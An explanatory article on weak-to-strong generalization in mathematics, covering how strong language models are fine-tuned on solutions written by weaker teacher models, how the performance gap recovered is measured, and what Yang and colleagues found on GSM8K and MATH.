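# Fine-tuning strong language models on mathematical solutions written by weaker models

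## How the experiment works and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers can improve its mathematics by training it further on worked solutions, which usually come from people or a more capable model. In weak-to-strong experiments, a smaller or less accurate model, the teacher, writes the solutions, and a stronger model, the student, trains on them. Some of the solutions are wrong, and the experiments test whether a student that copies them ends up no better than its teacher.

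The set-up comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper motivated by the limits of human supervision. Companies steer current models largely through human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of intricate code, its supervisors may be unable to tell reliably whether the code does what they wanted or is safe to run. Nobody could run the experiment on a system that far beyond people, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

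Burns and colleagues trained student models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much smaller teacher models. They used 22 yes/no language tasks, chess puzzles (first move only) and reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but by very different margins. On the yes/no tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically closed about half of the gap between that teacher and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. In reward modelling, it typically closed about a tenth. None of these tasks required a written solution, and they listed "complicated generative tasks" among the things still to try. Mathematics is a suitable task of this kind because a solution is long enough to go wrong in many places, but its final answer is easy to check.

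Burns and colleagues identify two weak points in the analogy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people write, including their errors, whereas today's student models have had little training in imitating the errors of small models. Copying the supervisor's mistakes may therefore be a bigger danger later than it is in the experiment. Today's students have also been trained on a great deal of text in which people perform the task well, and no such text would exist for a truly superhuman ability. This second problem applies fairly strongly to school and competition mathematics, since worked solutions are all over the web. Both differences would make present results look better than those humans would get when supervising superhuman models.

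### The procedure

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, carried the design over to written solutions. The full version goes as follows.

1. Split the training questions at random into two halves.
2. Fine-tune the teacher on the first half, using the gold solutions, that is, the correct reference solutions that come with the dataset.
3. Have the teacher write a solution to each question in the second half, for which it has seen no gold solution.
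4. Fine-tune the student on those questions and the teacher's solutions.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the student on the same questions with their gold solutions.

All the models then take the same test, on questions outside both halves.

Without the split, the teacher might reproduce gold solutions it had trained on, and its output would overstate its ability. The fifth step uses the same questions as the fourth so that the two copies of the student differ only in who wrote the solutions they trained on. Training the student on all of the teacher's solutions, right and wrong, is called naive fine-tuning. Many later methods discard some of those solutions before training.

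Some studies skip the second step and use a ready-made chat model as the teacher. Yang and colleagues did this in one experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, and argued that it is closer to the future situation, in which the supervisor relies on whatever skill it already has. This gives experimenters less control, because they no longer decide what the teacher is trained on. The 6,020 training questions in that experiment also had no solutions or answers, so Yang and colleagues could not train the second copy of the student.

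### What the training loss measures

Supervised fine-tuning, the training method in all of these steps, treats a solution as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and symbols. For a question q and a solution with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −[ log p(y₁ | q) + log p(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | q, y₁, …, y_T−1) ]

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, given the question and the teacher's preceding tokens. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize this sum, averaged over the dataset. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

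The formula treats every token in the teacher's solution the same way, whether it belongs to a right step, a wrong step or a turn of phrase, and it does not refer to the correct answer. Yang and colleagues give an example from their data in which John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The teacher overlooked the word "twice" and wrote that John has 10 + 5 = 15 roommates, but the right answer is 25. A student that is inclined to start with 2 × 10 has a high loss at that point, and the update makes the mistaken sum more likely. The loss also falls when the student learns something harmless, such as the teacher's habit of ending with "The answer is".

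Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, the student would minimize its loss by matching the teacher's predictions exactly, and would then get the same score as the teacher. But real training runs are short. Yang and colleagues trained their student on 6,000 or 7,000 questions, going through them two or three times, which leaves room for the student to pick up some of the teacher's habits and not others. Burns and colleagues found signs of this in their own tasks. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had certainly copied some errors, but larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Researchers in this area hope for elicitation, meaning that the student already has the ability and the teacher's solutions need only bring it out.

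### How a written solution differs from a label

In a yes/no task, the possible labels are fixed before training starts, and with balanced classes a blind guess is right half the time. Math problems have no fixed list of possible outputs, guessing gains almost nothing, and the same solution can be written in countless acceptable ways. Written solutions also omit the teacher's confidence. For the yes/no tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, which showed when the teacher had given a label, say, only a 55% chance of being correct. A single written solution includes no probability, so a lucky guess and a solid derivation appear equally certain.

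On the yes/no tasks, the most successful technique of Burns and colleagues raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) gives the technique's training target as (1 − α) times the teacher's probability plus α times the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, with α usually 0.5. This gives the student some credit for confidently disagreeing with the teacher. But the rounding requires a short list of possible answers, and Yang and colleagues note that the technique does not naturally extend to open-ended text.

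A written solution can also reach the right answer through wrong steps, for example when two errors cancel or the model arrives at the number by chance. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) warned of such false positives in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Yang and colleagues estimated how common they were in one batch of teacher solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had been filtered for likely correctness. The final answer was right in 89.8% of the batch, but when GPT-4o checked a sample step by step, it found only 72.5% free of errors. The second figure is approximate because GPT-4o can make mistakes, but a few misjudgements would not explain a gap of 17 points. Accuracy in this literature nearly always means the share of correct final answers, which overstates how often the reasoning is sound.

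Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on either full solutions or final answers alone. It solved 20.6% of test problems after training on full solutions and 5.2% after training on answers alone. The rest of the experiments all depend on solutions that set out their intermediate steps before the final answer, which are called chains of thought.

### The two standard tests

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, including 1,319 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. The gold solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts this to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each.

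Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that break them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says 42% of the same test's questions are invalid, but its chart labels the figure as precision at 50. That would mean 21 of the 50 questions that a statistical filter had flagged as suspicious contained real errors, which is not a reason to distrust the test as a whole.

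MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and problems from the AIME, a later and far harder round, are level 5. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must find how many different pairs he can choose. He can choose one pair of yellows or six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. Gold solutions put the final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the answer in the model's box, allowing for equivalent notations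 such as 0.5 and 1/2.

Most later work uses MATH-500, a subset of 500 test problems. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), OpenAI researchers put it together in 2023 as a representative sample. It has more hard problems than easy ones, with 43 at level 1, 90 at level 2, 105 at level 3, 128 at level 4 and 134 at level 5. Yang and colleagues tested on these 500 problems and divided the other 12,000 equally between teacher and student.

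When MATH appeared, the best language models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of its problems. The strongest models now have little room left to improve on either MATH or GSM8K. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists MATH-500 as saturated for the strongest models and finds that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on it. On GSM8K, the leaderboard site CodeSOTA puts frontier models above 94%, while models of 7 to 13 billion parameters still range from 60% to 90%. Frontier models can now solve much harder problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of the 100 research-level questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

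In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and no longer differ by more than chance. They found that 29 of the 60 tests they examined were saturated. By this definition, saturation depends on which models one compares. GSM8K and MATH can still separate the older and smaller models used as students in most weak-to-strong experiments, but they would be of little use for repeating those experiments with a student from the end of 2026, which would score near the maximum before any training.

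### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise a result in one number, the performance gap recovered or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak floor) / (gold-trained ceiling − weak floor)

The weak floor is the teacher's accuracy on the test. The gold-trained ceiling is the accuracy of the second copy of the student, which is trained on gold solutions. Suppose a teacher solves 30% of the test problems, its student 45% and the gold-trained copy 60%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well with the teacher's flawed solutions as the other copy did with gold ones. The PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher. It can exceed 1 because gold solutions, though correct, are not necessarily the ones a student learns most from.

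The PGR formula doesn't account for the student's accuracy before training. In the invented example, suppose the student could already solve 50% of the problems before it saw the teacher's training data. The PGR is still 0.5, but the student's accuracy has fallen from 50% to 45%. The trained student's score should therefore be compared with three others. Comparing it with the weak floor shows whether the student outdid its teacher. Comparing it with the untrained-student baseline shows whether the training helped, and comparing it with the gold-trained ceiling shows how much the teacher's mistakes lowered the student's accuracy.

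The untrained-student baseline is the easiest of these baselines to get wrong because it depends heavily on the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. It solved 12.4% of the problems when given only the question and 18.4% when also told to think step by step. With four worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), it solved 56.5%, even though a much weaker model had written the examples and nobody had checked them. A fine-tuned student that solved 40% would therefore score more than 20 points above either of the first two baselines but 16.5 points below the third. The few-shot baseline is fairer because a model without examples may fail only because the prompt doesn't show what form the answer should take. Burns and colleagues found similarly that, on their language tasks, prompting the largest models with five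 examples came close to fine-tuning.

### How large a difference has to be

A test is a sample of questions, and another sample of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. For a model with true accuracy p on a test of n questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). This error is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. The test sizes below are those of GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AMC 2023 set. The last is a small competition test of 40 problems, which *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) takes from that year's AMC 12.

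| Test questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Standard error at 10% or 90% | 95% range at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 1.4 points | 0.8 points | ± 2.7 points |
| 500 (MATH-500) | 2.2 points | 1.3 points | ± 4.4 points |
| 40 (AMC 2023) | 7.9 points | 4.7 points | ± 15.5 points |

On the 40-problem test, each question is worth 2.5 points, so a 10-point lead can easily be luck. Small samples also affect the results by difficulty level on MATH-500, where level 1 has only 43 problems.

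The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For two models near 50% on MATH-500, this is 3.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of about 6 points or more. This threshold is somewhat too strict if both models answered the same questions, because they tend to find the same ones hard and part of the noise cancels. The formula accounts only for noise from the choice of questions. Training the same student twice with a different random order of the data also gives different scores, and measuring this variation requires repeated runs, such as the three that Cobbe and colleagues made for most of their results.

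Noise in any of the three accuracies affects the PGR, and the effect is larger when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. In the example above, the gap is 30 points, so one standard error in the student's GSM8K accuracy shifts the PGR by only about 0.05. On a hard test of 500 questions where the teacher solves 12%, the student 15% and the gold-trained copy 18%, the PGR is again 0.5, but one standard error in the student's accuracy shifts it by 0.27.

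## Llama 2 70B trained on grade-school solutions from three smaller models

In July 2024, Yang and colleagues published the first full weak-to-strong test on written solutions. Their student was Llama 2 70B, which had only been pretrained on general text. The teachers were Google's Gemma 2B, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They tested the method on GSM8K and on competition problems. The GSM8K results are clearer. On the competition problems, one fine-tuned student scored below its teacher.

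GSM8K has only 7,473 training questions, so splitting them between the teacher and the student would have given each about 3,700. Yang and colleagues expanded each half to 7,000 with similar material from an earlier project by Chern, Zou and colleagues (2023).

Yang and colleagues updated all of the teachers' weights during training, but they trained the student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which requires far fewer computing resources for a 70-billion-parameter model. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction BA to a weight matrix W, where BA is the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. Training changes only B and A. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it has 64 million entries. If B has, for example, 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they have 256,000 entries in total. The student went through the solutions twice in batches of eight, for a total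 of 1,750 updates. In the main tests, each model had one try per question and always generated its most probable next token.

These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported that the 70B model solved 56.8% of GSM8K with eight worked examples in its prompt, about the same as GPT-3.5 (57.1%) and far below GPT-4 (92.0%). By January 2025 frontier models solved about 95% (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025), and some developers had stopped reporting a score. Yang and colleagues switched to a harder test for Llama 3 70B, because a few examples in the prompt brought out most of what it could do on GSM8K, and further training gained little or lowered its score.

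### Training on every solution

Naive fine-tuning on all 7,000 of the teacher's solutions gave these results.

| Teacher | Weak floor | Student after naive fine-tuning | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 25.17% | 29.04% | 3.87 points | 8.27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.81% | 42.38% | 8.57 points | 22.47% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.51% | 61.33% | 1.82 points | 14.63% |

The student outscored its teacher in every pairing, but only the gain over Llama 2 7B is large. With 1,319 test questions, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of 1.7 to 1.9 points. The gain over Llama 2 7B is more than four times that, and the gain over Gemma is a little more than twice. The gain over Mistral is less than one standard error, so the student trained on Mistral's solutions may be no better than Mistral. Yang and colleagues report one score per pairing, so the variation between training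 runs is unknown.

The gold-trained ceiling was 71.95%. The table allows a check on this figure, since rearranging the PGR formula gives

ceiling = floor + (student − floor) / PGR

For Gemma, the ceiling is 25.17 + 3.87 / 0.0827 = 71.97. For Llama 2 and Mistral, it is 71.95. The same ceiling therefore applies to all three teachers, which explains why Mistral has a higher PGR than Gemma even though its student gained fewer points. Mistral was only 12 points below the ceiling, compared with 47 for Gemma. Yang and colleagues saw no meaningful pattern in the PGRs of different teachers and preferred to compare plain accuracies.

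Other groups got quite different ceilings from the same model. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the standard GSM8K training set and reached 63.2%. Chern and colleagues, whose material makes up almost half of the training data here, reached 83.62% with supervised fine-tuning alone. The runs probably differ in more than their solutions, but the 20-point spread shows how much the ceiling depends on training data and settings. If everything else had stayed the same, Mistral's PGR would have been 49% with a ceiling of 63.2% and 8% with a ceiling of 83.62%. Gemma's would have stayed between 7% and 10%, because the gap between its own score and the ceiling is much wider.

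The weak teacher's accuracy, which serves as the floor, also depends on how the teacher was trained. The Llama 2 7B teacher solved 33.81% of problems after training on 7,000 gold solutions, whereas Yuan and colleagues reached 41.6% with the same base model and the standard training set. A better-trained teacher would have left the student less room to improve on it.

### Four examples in the prompt

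Yang and colleagues also prompted the untrained student with four randomly chosen solutions from one teacher at a time. The student solved 56.48% of the test problems with Gemma's solutions (the few-shot score mentioned earlier), 59.06% with Llama 2 7B's, and 61.56% with Mistral's.

The student therefore scored 27 points lower after training on all of Gemma's solutions than when it was shown four of them, a difference of about 360 test problems. With Llama 2 7B as the teacher, training lowered the score by 17 points, and with Mistral it made no difference.

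With few-shot prompting, Llama 2 70B could already solve more than half of the problems, but after naive training on Gemma's solutions it solved only 29.04%. Training therefore lost about half of the accuracy the model could show before, even though the trained model scored higher than both Gemma (25.17%) and its own zero-shot result (18.35%). The few-shot score is consistent with Meta's published result for the model with eight examples, which is almost identical at 56.8%.

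The PGR formula also works for a prompted student. Prompting with four examples, without training, recovered 67% of the gap with Gemma as the weak model, 66% with Llama 2 7B and 16% with Mistral. Naive fine-tuning recovered 8%, 22% and 15%, respectively. A training method that raised the PGR with Gemma from 8% to 67% would therefore be a large improvement over naive fine-tuning, but it would only match four-example prompting.

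The trained student appears to have answered the test questions without examples, so its low score might mean that it had lost the ability or only that it had picked up Gemma's way of solving problems. Giving it the same four examples would help to tell these apart, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

Gemma's solutions worked as examples, although only about one in four had the right answer if Gemma did about as well on the training questions as on the test. Earlier work on prompting suggests why the wrong answers did so little harm. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the worked examples in a prompt so that the steps no longer made sense. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42 and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The rewritten solution first calculates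 that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, and later subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

On 800 GSM8K questions, a GPT-3 model from 2022 scored 48.5% with the valid examples, 39.5% with the nonsensical ones and 15.4% with examples that gave only answers. Accuracy fell to 11.0% when the numbers and wording in the examples were unrelated to the question they were meant to solve. Wang and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model what a solution should look like, and that the ability to reason comes from pretraining. Later models were even less sensitive to invalid examples. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), GPT-4 solved 89.8% of GSM8K questions with valid examples and 89.5% with invalid ones, and ChatGPT did slightly better with the invalid ones. Gemma's case is not an exact parallel, because the nonsensical chocolate solution still ends in the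 right answer and most of Gemma's solutions probably did not. Training also differs from prompting, because four examples can show a model the format without changing its weights, while 1,750 updates also push it towards Gemma's arithmetic and misreadings.

With a more carefully selected set of examples, the student's few-shot score in the Gemma experiment rose from 56.48% to 64.06%, higher than any score it reached through supervised fine-tuning with the original examples, including the more selective methods described below. Yang and colleagues leave open how to find such examples without knowing which solutions are right. Because changing the examples moved the score by almost 8 points, the few-shot baseline is uncertain, and the differences between the three teachers' examples may partly reflect which four solutions happened to be used.

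A strong student has less to gain from fine-tuning. When Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on the standard GSM8K solutions, the 7B model improved from a few-shot score of 14.6% to 41.6%, but the 70B model improved only from 56.8% to 63.2%. If human-written solutions add only about 6 points, training on solutions from a teacher that gets three in four problems wrong would improve the student only if the errors did very little harm.

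### Selecting solutions by agreement

Yang and colleagues' remedy was to leave out solutions that were probably wrong. Their filter needs no answer key:

1. The student solves each training question with four of the teacher's solutions in its prompt.
2. A program compares the student's final answer with the teacher's.
3. If the answers match, the question stays in the training set. Otherwise it drops out.

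Each remaining question now has two solutions, one by the teacher and one by the student, and either can serve as training data.

In the roommates problem, the teacher missed the word "twice" and answered 15 instead of 25. If the student's own few-shot solution doubles 10 to get 20 and adds 5 to get 25, the answers differ and the filter drops the question, removing both the teacher's mistake and the student's correct solution. If the student also misses "twice" and answers 15, the answers match and the filter keeps the mistake.

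Agreement between teacher and student is a good sign that a mathematical answer is correct because there are so many possible wrong answers. Suppose each model is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 36% of questions and wrong on 16%. In a yes/no task, two wrong answers are always the same, so 69% of agreements (36 out of 52) would be correct. If the answers are numbers and two wrong answers match only one time in twenty, 98% would be correct. Real models' errors aren't independent, since a confusing sentence can mislead both in the same way, and the actual figures were a little lower. Later researchers tried other signs of correctness, such as the teacher's self-consistency in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025).

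In addition to Llama 2 7B's selected solutions, GPT-4o checked solutions from the other two teachers and from the student itself step by step, with up to 1,000 of each kind.

| Teacher | Final answer correct | Teacher's solutions with no wrong step | Student's solutions with no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 87.97% | 73.10% | 73.80% |
| Llama 2 7B | 89.82% | 72.50% | 76.50% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.38% | 80.10% | 77.90% |

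The filter keeps only solutions where the teacher and student reach the same final answer, so the share of correct answers is the same for both. For Gemma, filtering raises that share from about 25% to 88%, but it also makes the training set much smaller. If Gemma's accuracy on the training questions was close to its test score, it solved about 1,760 of the 7,000, and the filter can't have kept more than about 2,000 solutions. These will mostly have been for the easier questions, because the filter keeps a correct solution only when the teacher could solve the problem.

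To test the selection, Yang and colleagues compared it with training on all the solutions and with training only on those whose final answer was correct. Training only on correct solutions needs the answer key, so it wouldn't be possible in a real weak-to-strong situation. They made both comparisons for the teacher's solutions and for the student's own few-shot solutions. The columns give the student's test accuracy with each teacher, in per cent.

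| Training data | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (four examples in the prompt) | 56.48 | 59.06 | 61.56 |
| Teacher's solutions, all | 29.04 | 42.38 | 61.33 |
| Teacher's solutions, correct answers only | 46.40 | 54.21 | 67.55 |
| Teacher's solutions, selected by agreement | 42.91 | 53.68 | 65.96 |
| Student's own solutions, all | 58.61 | 59.14 | 62.32 |
| Student's own solutions, correct answers only | 63.86 | 64.29 | 66.64 |
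| Student's own solutions, selected by agreement | 59.21 | 61.71 | 65.43 |

Much of the harm to the student's accuracy clearly came from solutions with wrong answers. Removing them raised its accuracy by 17 points with Gemma's solutions, 12 with Llama 2 7B's and 6 with Mistral's, even though this left fewer solutions to train on. Selection by agreement achieved most of this gain without an answer key, coming within 4 points of the correct-answer filter for Gemma, 2 for Mistral and 1 for Llama 2 7B.

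But wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. When the student trained only on Gemma's correct answers, it scored 46.40%, still 10 points below its few-shot score. When it trained only on Llama 2 7B's correct answers, it was 5 points below. The student may have had too little data. Yuan and colleagues found that better models need more solutions before fine-tuning beats few-shot prompting, and Gemma produced relatively few correct ones. They also added correct solutions by 7B and 13B models to the standard training set, which helped a 33B model but not a 65B one, so correct solutions from weaker models may add little for a strong student.

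The two rows for selection by agreement allow a stricter comparison, because the teacher's and student's solutions there are for the same questions and reach the same final answers. With Gemma as the teacher, the student reached 42.91% when it trained on Gemma's solutions and 59.21% when it trained on its own. The two sets are equal in size, question difficulty and share of correct answers, and GPT-4o found almost the same share of flawless solutions in each, so the remaining explanation for the 16-point difference is how the solutions were written.

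Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would have written itself. This fits the Gemma and Llama 2 results, but familiarity can't be the only factor, because training on the gold solutions, which the student didn't write, gave the highest score in the experiment up to this point. The detail in a solution may also matter. In the roommates problem, the teacher's solution is a single sum, while the student's works out the doubling first and then adds the five. A student that learns to write shorter solutions has fewer chances to account for a word like "twice". Nobody measured the length of the solutions in this experiment, so this explanation is only a guess.

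The student's own solutions also show that it depended little on Gemma. Training on all of them gave 58.61%, and Gemma's only contribution to that result was four examples in a prompt. Using Gemma's answers to select among the solutions added 0.6 points, compared with 2.6 for Llama 2 7B's answers and 3.1 for Mistral's. A perfect filter would have added between 4 and 5. Each of these gains is small compared with the noise, but they rise with the teacher's accuracy, as one would expect if agreement with a better teacher is more informative.

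Only Mistral's solutions were worth training on. Selected by agreement, they brought the student to 65.96%, about the same as its own solutions did. (A chart in the same paper shows slightly different scores for these two runs, in the reverse order.) Combining both sets gave 68.08%, better than either alone. With Gemma, the combined set gave 53.22%, lower than the student's own solutions alone. Mistral was weaker than the student could become with gold solutions, but about as good as the student before training. After its own training on gold solutions, Mistral solved 59.51% of the test, while the student solved between 56% and 62% with examples in its prompt.

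### A second round and preference training

Yang and colleagues then added two steps. First they repeated the selection, this time comparing the answers of two trained students, one trained on the teacher's selected solutions and the other on its own. The best scores after this second round were 60.12% with Gemma, 63.76% with Llama 2 7B and 68.39% with Mistral, or PGRs of 75%, 79% and 71%. Then they used preference training, which takes two solutions to the same problem and makes the model more likely to produce one relative to the other. They started from the students trained on both sets of selected solutions, which scored 56.03%, 62.62% and 68.39%. Each student wrote ten solutions per question, and if at least six had the same answer, that answer counted as correct. If eight of ten solutions to the roommates problem end in 25, the teacher's 15 counts as wrong, and training favors one of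 the student's eight solutions over the teacher's. If the teacher had also answered 25, its solution would have been favored over one of the student's two that disagreed. Two preference algorithms raised the scores, DPO to 64.52%, 66.19% and 70.96%, and ORPO to 63.91%, 68.16% and 72.18%. The last figure is level with the gold-trained ceiling of 71.95%. The teacher's solutions seem to have been essential. When they built the pairs from the student's own solutions alone, in a test with Llama 2 7B as the teacher and DPO as the algorithm, accuracy went from 62.62% to 62.40%.

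## The same student on competition problems

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on MATH with the same student and teachers, with 6,000 problems in each half of the data and MATH-500 as the test. With Gemma 2B as the teacher, the student scored 10.0% after naive fine-tuning, slightly below the teacher's 11.6%. They concluded from this that the method, which had worked on yes/no tasks, chess and reward modelling, is inadequate for hard reasoning problems.

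Their tables give the PGR for each teacher but not every accuracy behind it. The PGR formula supplies the rest. For Gemma, with a PGR of −25.81%,

ceiling = 11.6 + (10.0 − 11.6) / (−0.2581) = 17.8

The gold-trained student therefore solved 17.8% of the test (89 of 500 problems). Given that ceiling, Mistral's PGR and its student's score of 14.4% imply that Mistral itself scored 13.6%. For Llama 2 7B, the best student from the selective method scored 14.0%, a PGR of 71.64%, which implies a teacher score of 4.4%. The PGR for naive fine-tuning then implies that the naively trained student scored 5.8%. Asterisks mark these calculated values.

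| Teacher | Weak floor | Student after naive fine-tuning | Difference in problems solved | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.4%* | 5.8%* | +7 | 10.45% |
| Gemma 2B | 11.6% | 10.0% | −8 | −25.81% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.6%* | 14.4% | +4 | 19.05% |

### Whether naive fine-tuning did harm

Gemma's student solved 8 fewer problems than its teacher, a difference of 1.6 points. The formula for two separate scores gives this difference a standard error of 2.0 points, which is too large for models that took the same test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models question by question and found that the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For Gemma and its student, this is 1.4 points.

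Applying the rule here means assuming that one model succeeds and the other fails on about 48 of the 500 problems. For example, Gemma might have solved 28 that its student missed, and the student 20 that Gemma missed. If each of those 48 were equally likely to favor either model, a lead of about 7 would be typical, so a lead of 8 is unremarkable. The rule is only a rough guide here, because Wang found an exception for chains of thought generated with little randomness, and Yang and colleagues always took the most probable next token. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired differences, which would remove the need for this estimate, but Yang and colleagues give only totals.

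The gains over the other two teachers are no more reliable. Across all three pairings, the teachers solved 148 problems in 1,500 attempts and their students solved 151, so naive fine-tuning on MATH produced students about as accurate as their teachers. The negative PGR doesn't prove that any student became worse than its teacher. It looks large because Gemma is only 31 problems below the ceiling. Mistral is 21 problems below, so one more correct answer moves the PGR by almost 5 percentage points.

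The other two comparisons give better evidence of harm. The gold-trained student solved 89 problems and the student trained on Gemma's solutions solved 50, too large a difference to be chance. Meta's *Llama 2* report gives a MATH score of 13.5% for the student before training. Yang and colleagues got 6.4% from the same model when they gave it just the question, and 7.2% when they also told it to think step by step, but those scores are low partly because the prompts included no examples. Compared with Meta's figure, training on Gemma's solutions lowered the score by 3.5 points and training on Llama 2 7B's lowered it by 7.7. Meta may have used a different prompt and different test problems, so the smaller drop is only suggestive, but the larger one is several times the standard error. Training on Mistral's solutions made no clear difference.

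The conclusion that naive fine-tuning works poorly on these problems is therefore fairly well supported, but the result Yang and colleagues cite for it, that Gemma's student scored below Gemma, is weak evidence.

### A shortage of correct solutions

Such weak teachers provide little usable training data. Gemma reached the right answer on 644 of its 6,000 training problems and Mistral on 861. The agreement filter kept only 448 of Gemma's solutions and 584 of Mistral's. The size of Llama 2 7B's set isn't stated, but 334 is the smallest size that fits all the percentages reported for it.

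Three passes over 448 solutions in batches of eight give 168 updates, compared with 2,250 for the full 6,000. Yang and colleagues thought this was too few for the student to learn much, so they added randomly chosen problems on which the two models had disagreed, bringing the sets to 1,000 for Gemma and 2,000 for Mistral. The additions made the sets much less accurate. Only 30.4% of Gemma's solutions and 24.8% of Mistral's had the right final answer, compared with 46.1% for Llama 2 7B's set, which was apparently left as it was. On GSM8K, the same filter had produced sets that were 88% to 92% correct.

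The random additions are only part of the reason. Gemma's topped-up set contained 304 correct solutions, and 552 of its 1,000 problems came from the 5,552 on which the models disagreed. If x of the 448 agreed solutions were correct, then

x + (644 − x) × 552/5,552 = 304

and x is about 267, or 60% of the agreed solutions. The same calculation for Mistral gives 63%. Agreement was a much poorer sign of correctness on MATH because both models were wrong on most problems. By this estimate, their wrong answers matched only about 4% of the time, but 4% of nearly 5,000 problems is close to 200 false agreements, set against fewer than 300 true ones for Gemma. On GSM8K there were many more correct answers to agree on, so accidental matches mattered less.

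The next table gives the student's test accuracy after training on each set, in per cent. (One appendix table in the paper has the topped-up scores for Gemma and Mistral the other way round. The order here is the one that fits the published PGRs and the preference-training results.)

| Training data | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solutions, all 6,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Teacher's solutions, correct answers only | 15.6 | 16.6 |
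| Teacher's solutions, selected by agreement | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| Student's own solutions, selected by agreement | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Both selected sets | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| Teacher's selected solutions, topped up | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| Student's selected solutions, topped up | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| Both topped-up sets | 14.2 | 14.8 |

The student trained on Gemma's 644 correct solutions scored 15.6%, solving 28 more problems than the one trained on all 6,000 of Gemma's solutions and only 11 fewer than the one trained on gold solutions. Training on Mistral's 861 correct solutions gave 16.6%, within 6 problems of the gold-trained student. So although Gemma solved only about one problem in nine, its solutions were nearly as useful as the gold ones once the incorrect ones were filtered out using the answer key. The gap was small partly because even the gold solutions helped little. Training on 6,000 of them brought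 Llama 2 70B only about 4 points above the score Meta had reported before any fine-tuning.

Selection without the answer key worked much less well than on GSM8K. For Gemma's solutions it recovered 1.0 of the 5.6 points that the correct-answer filter gained, and for Mistral's it gave a lower score than no selection. The effects of topping up were inconsistent. The largest was in the Gemma experiment, where training the student on more of its own solutions raised its score from 11.4% to 15.6%, even though roughly nine in ten of the added solutions must have been wrong. Perhaps the student needed more practice in setting out answers, whether or not they were right. But the same change lowered the score by 2 points in the Mistral experiment, and one run of each is not enough to tell whether this explanation is correct.

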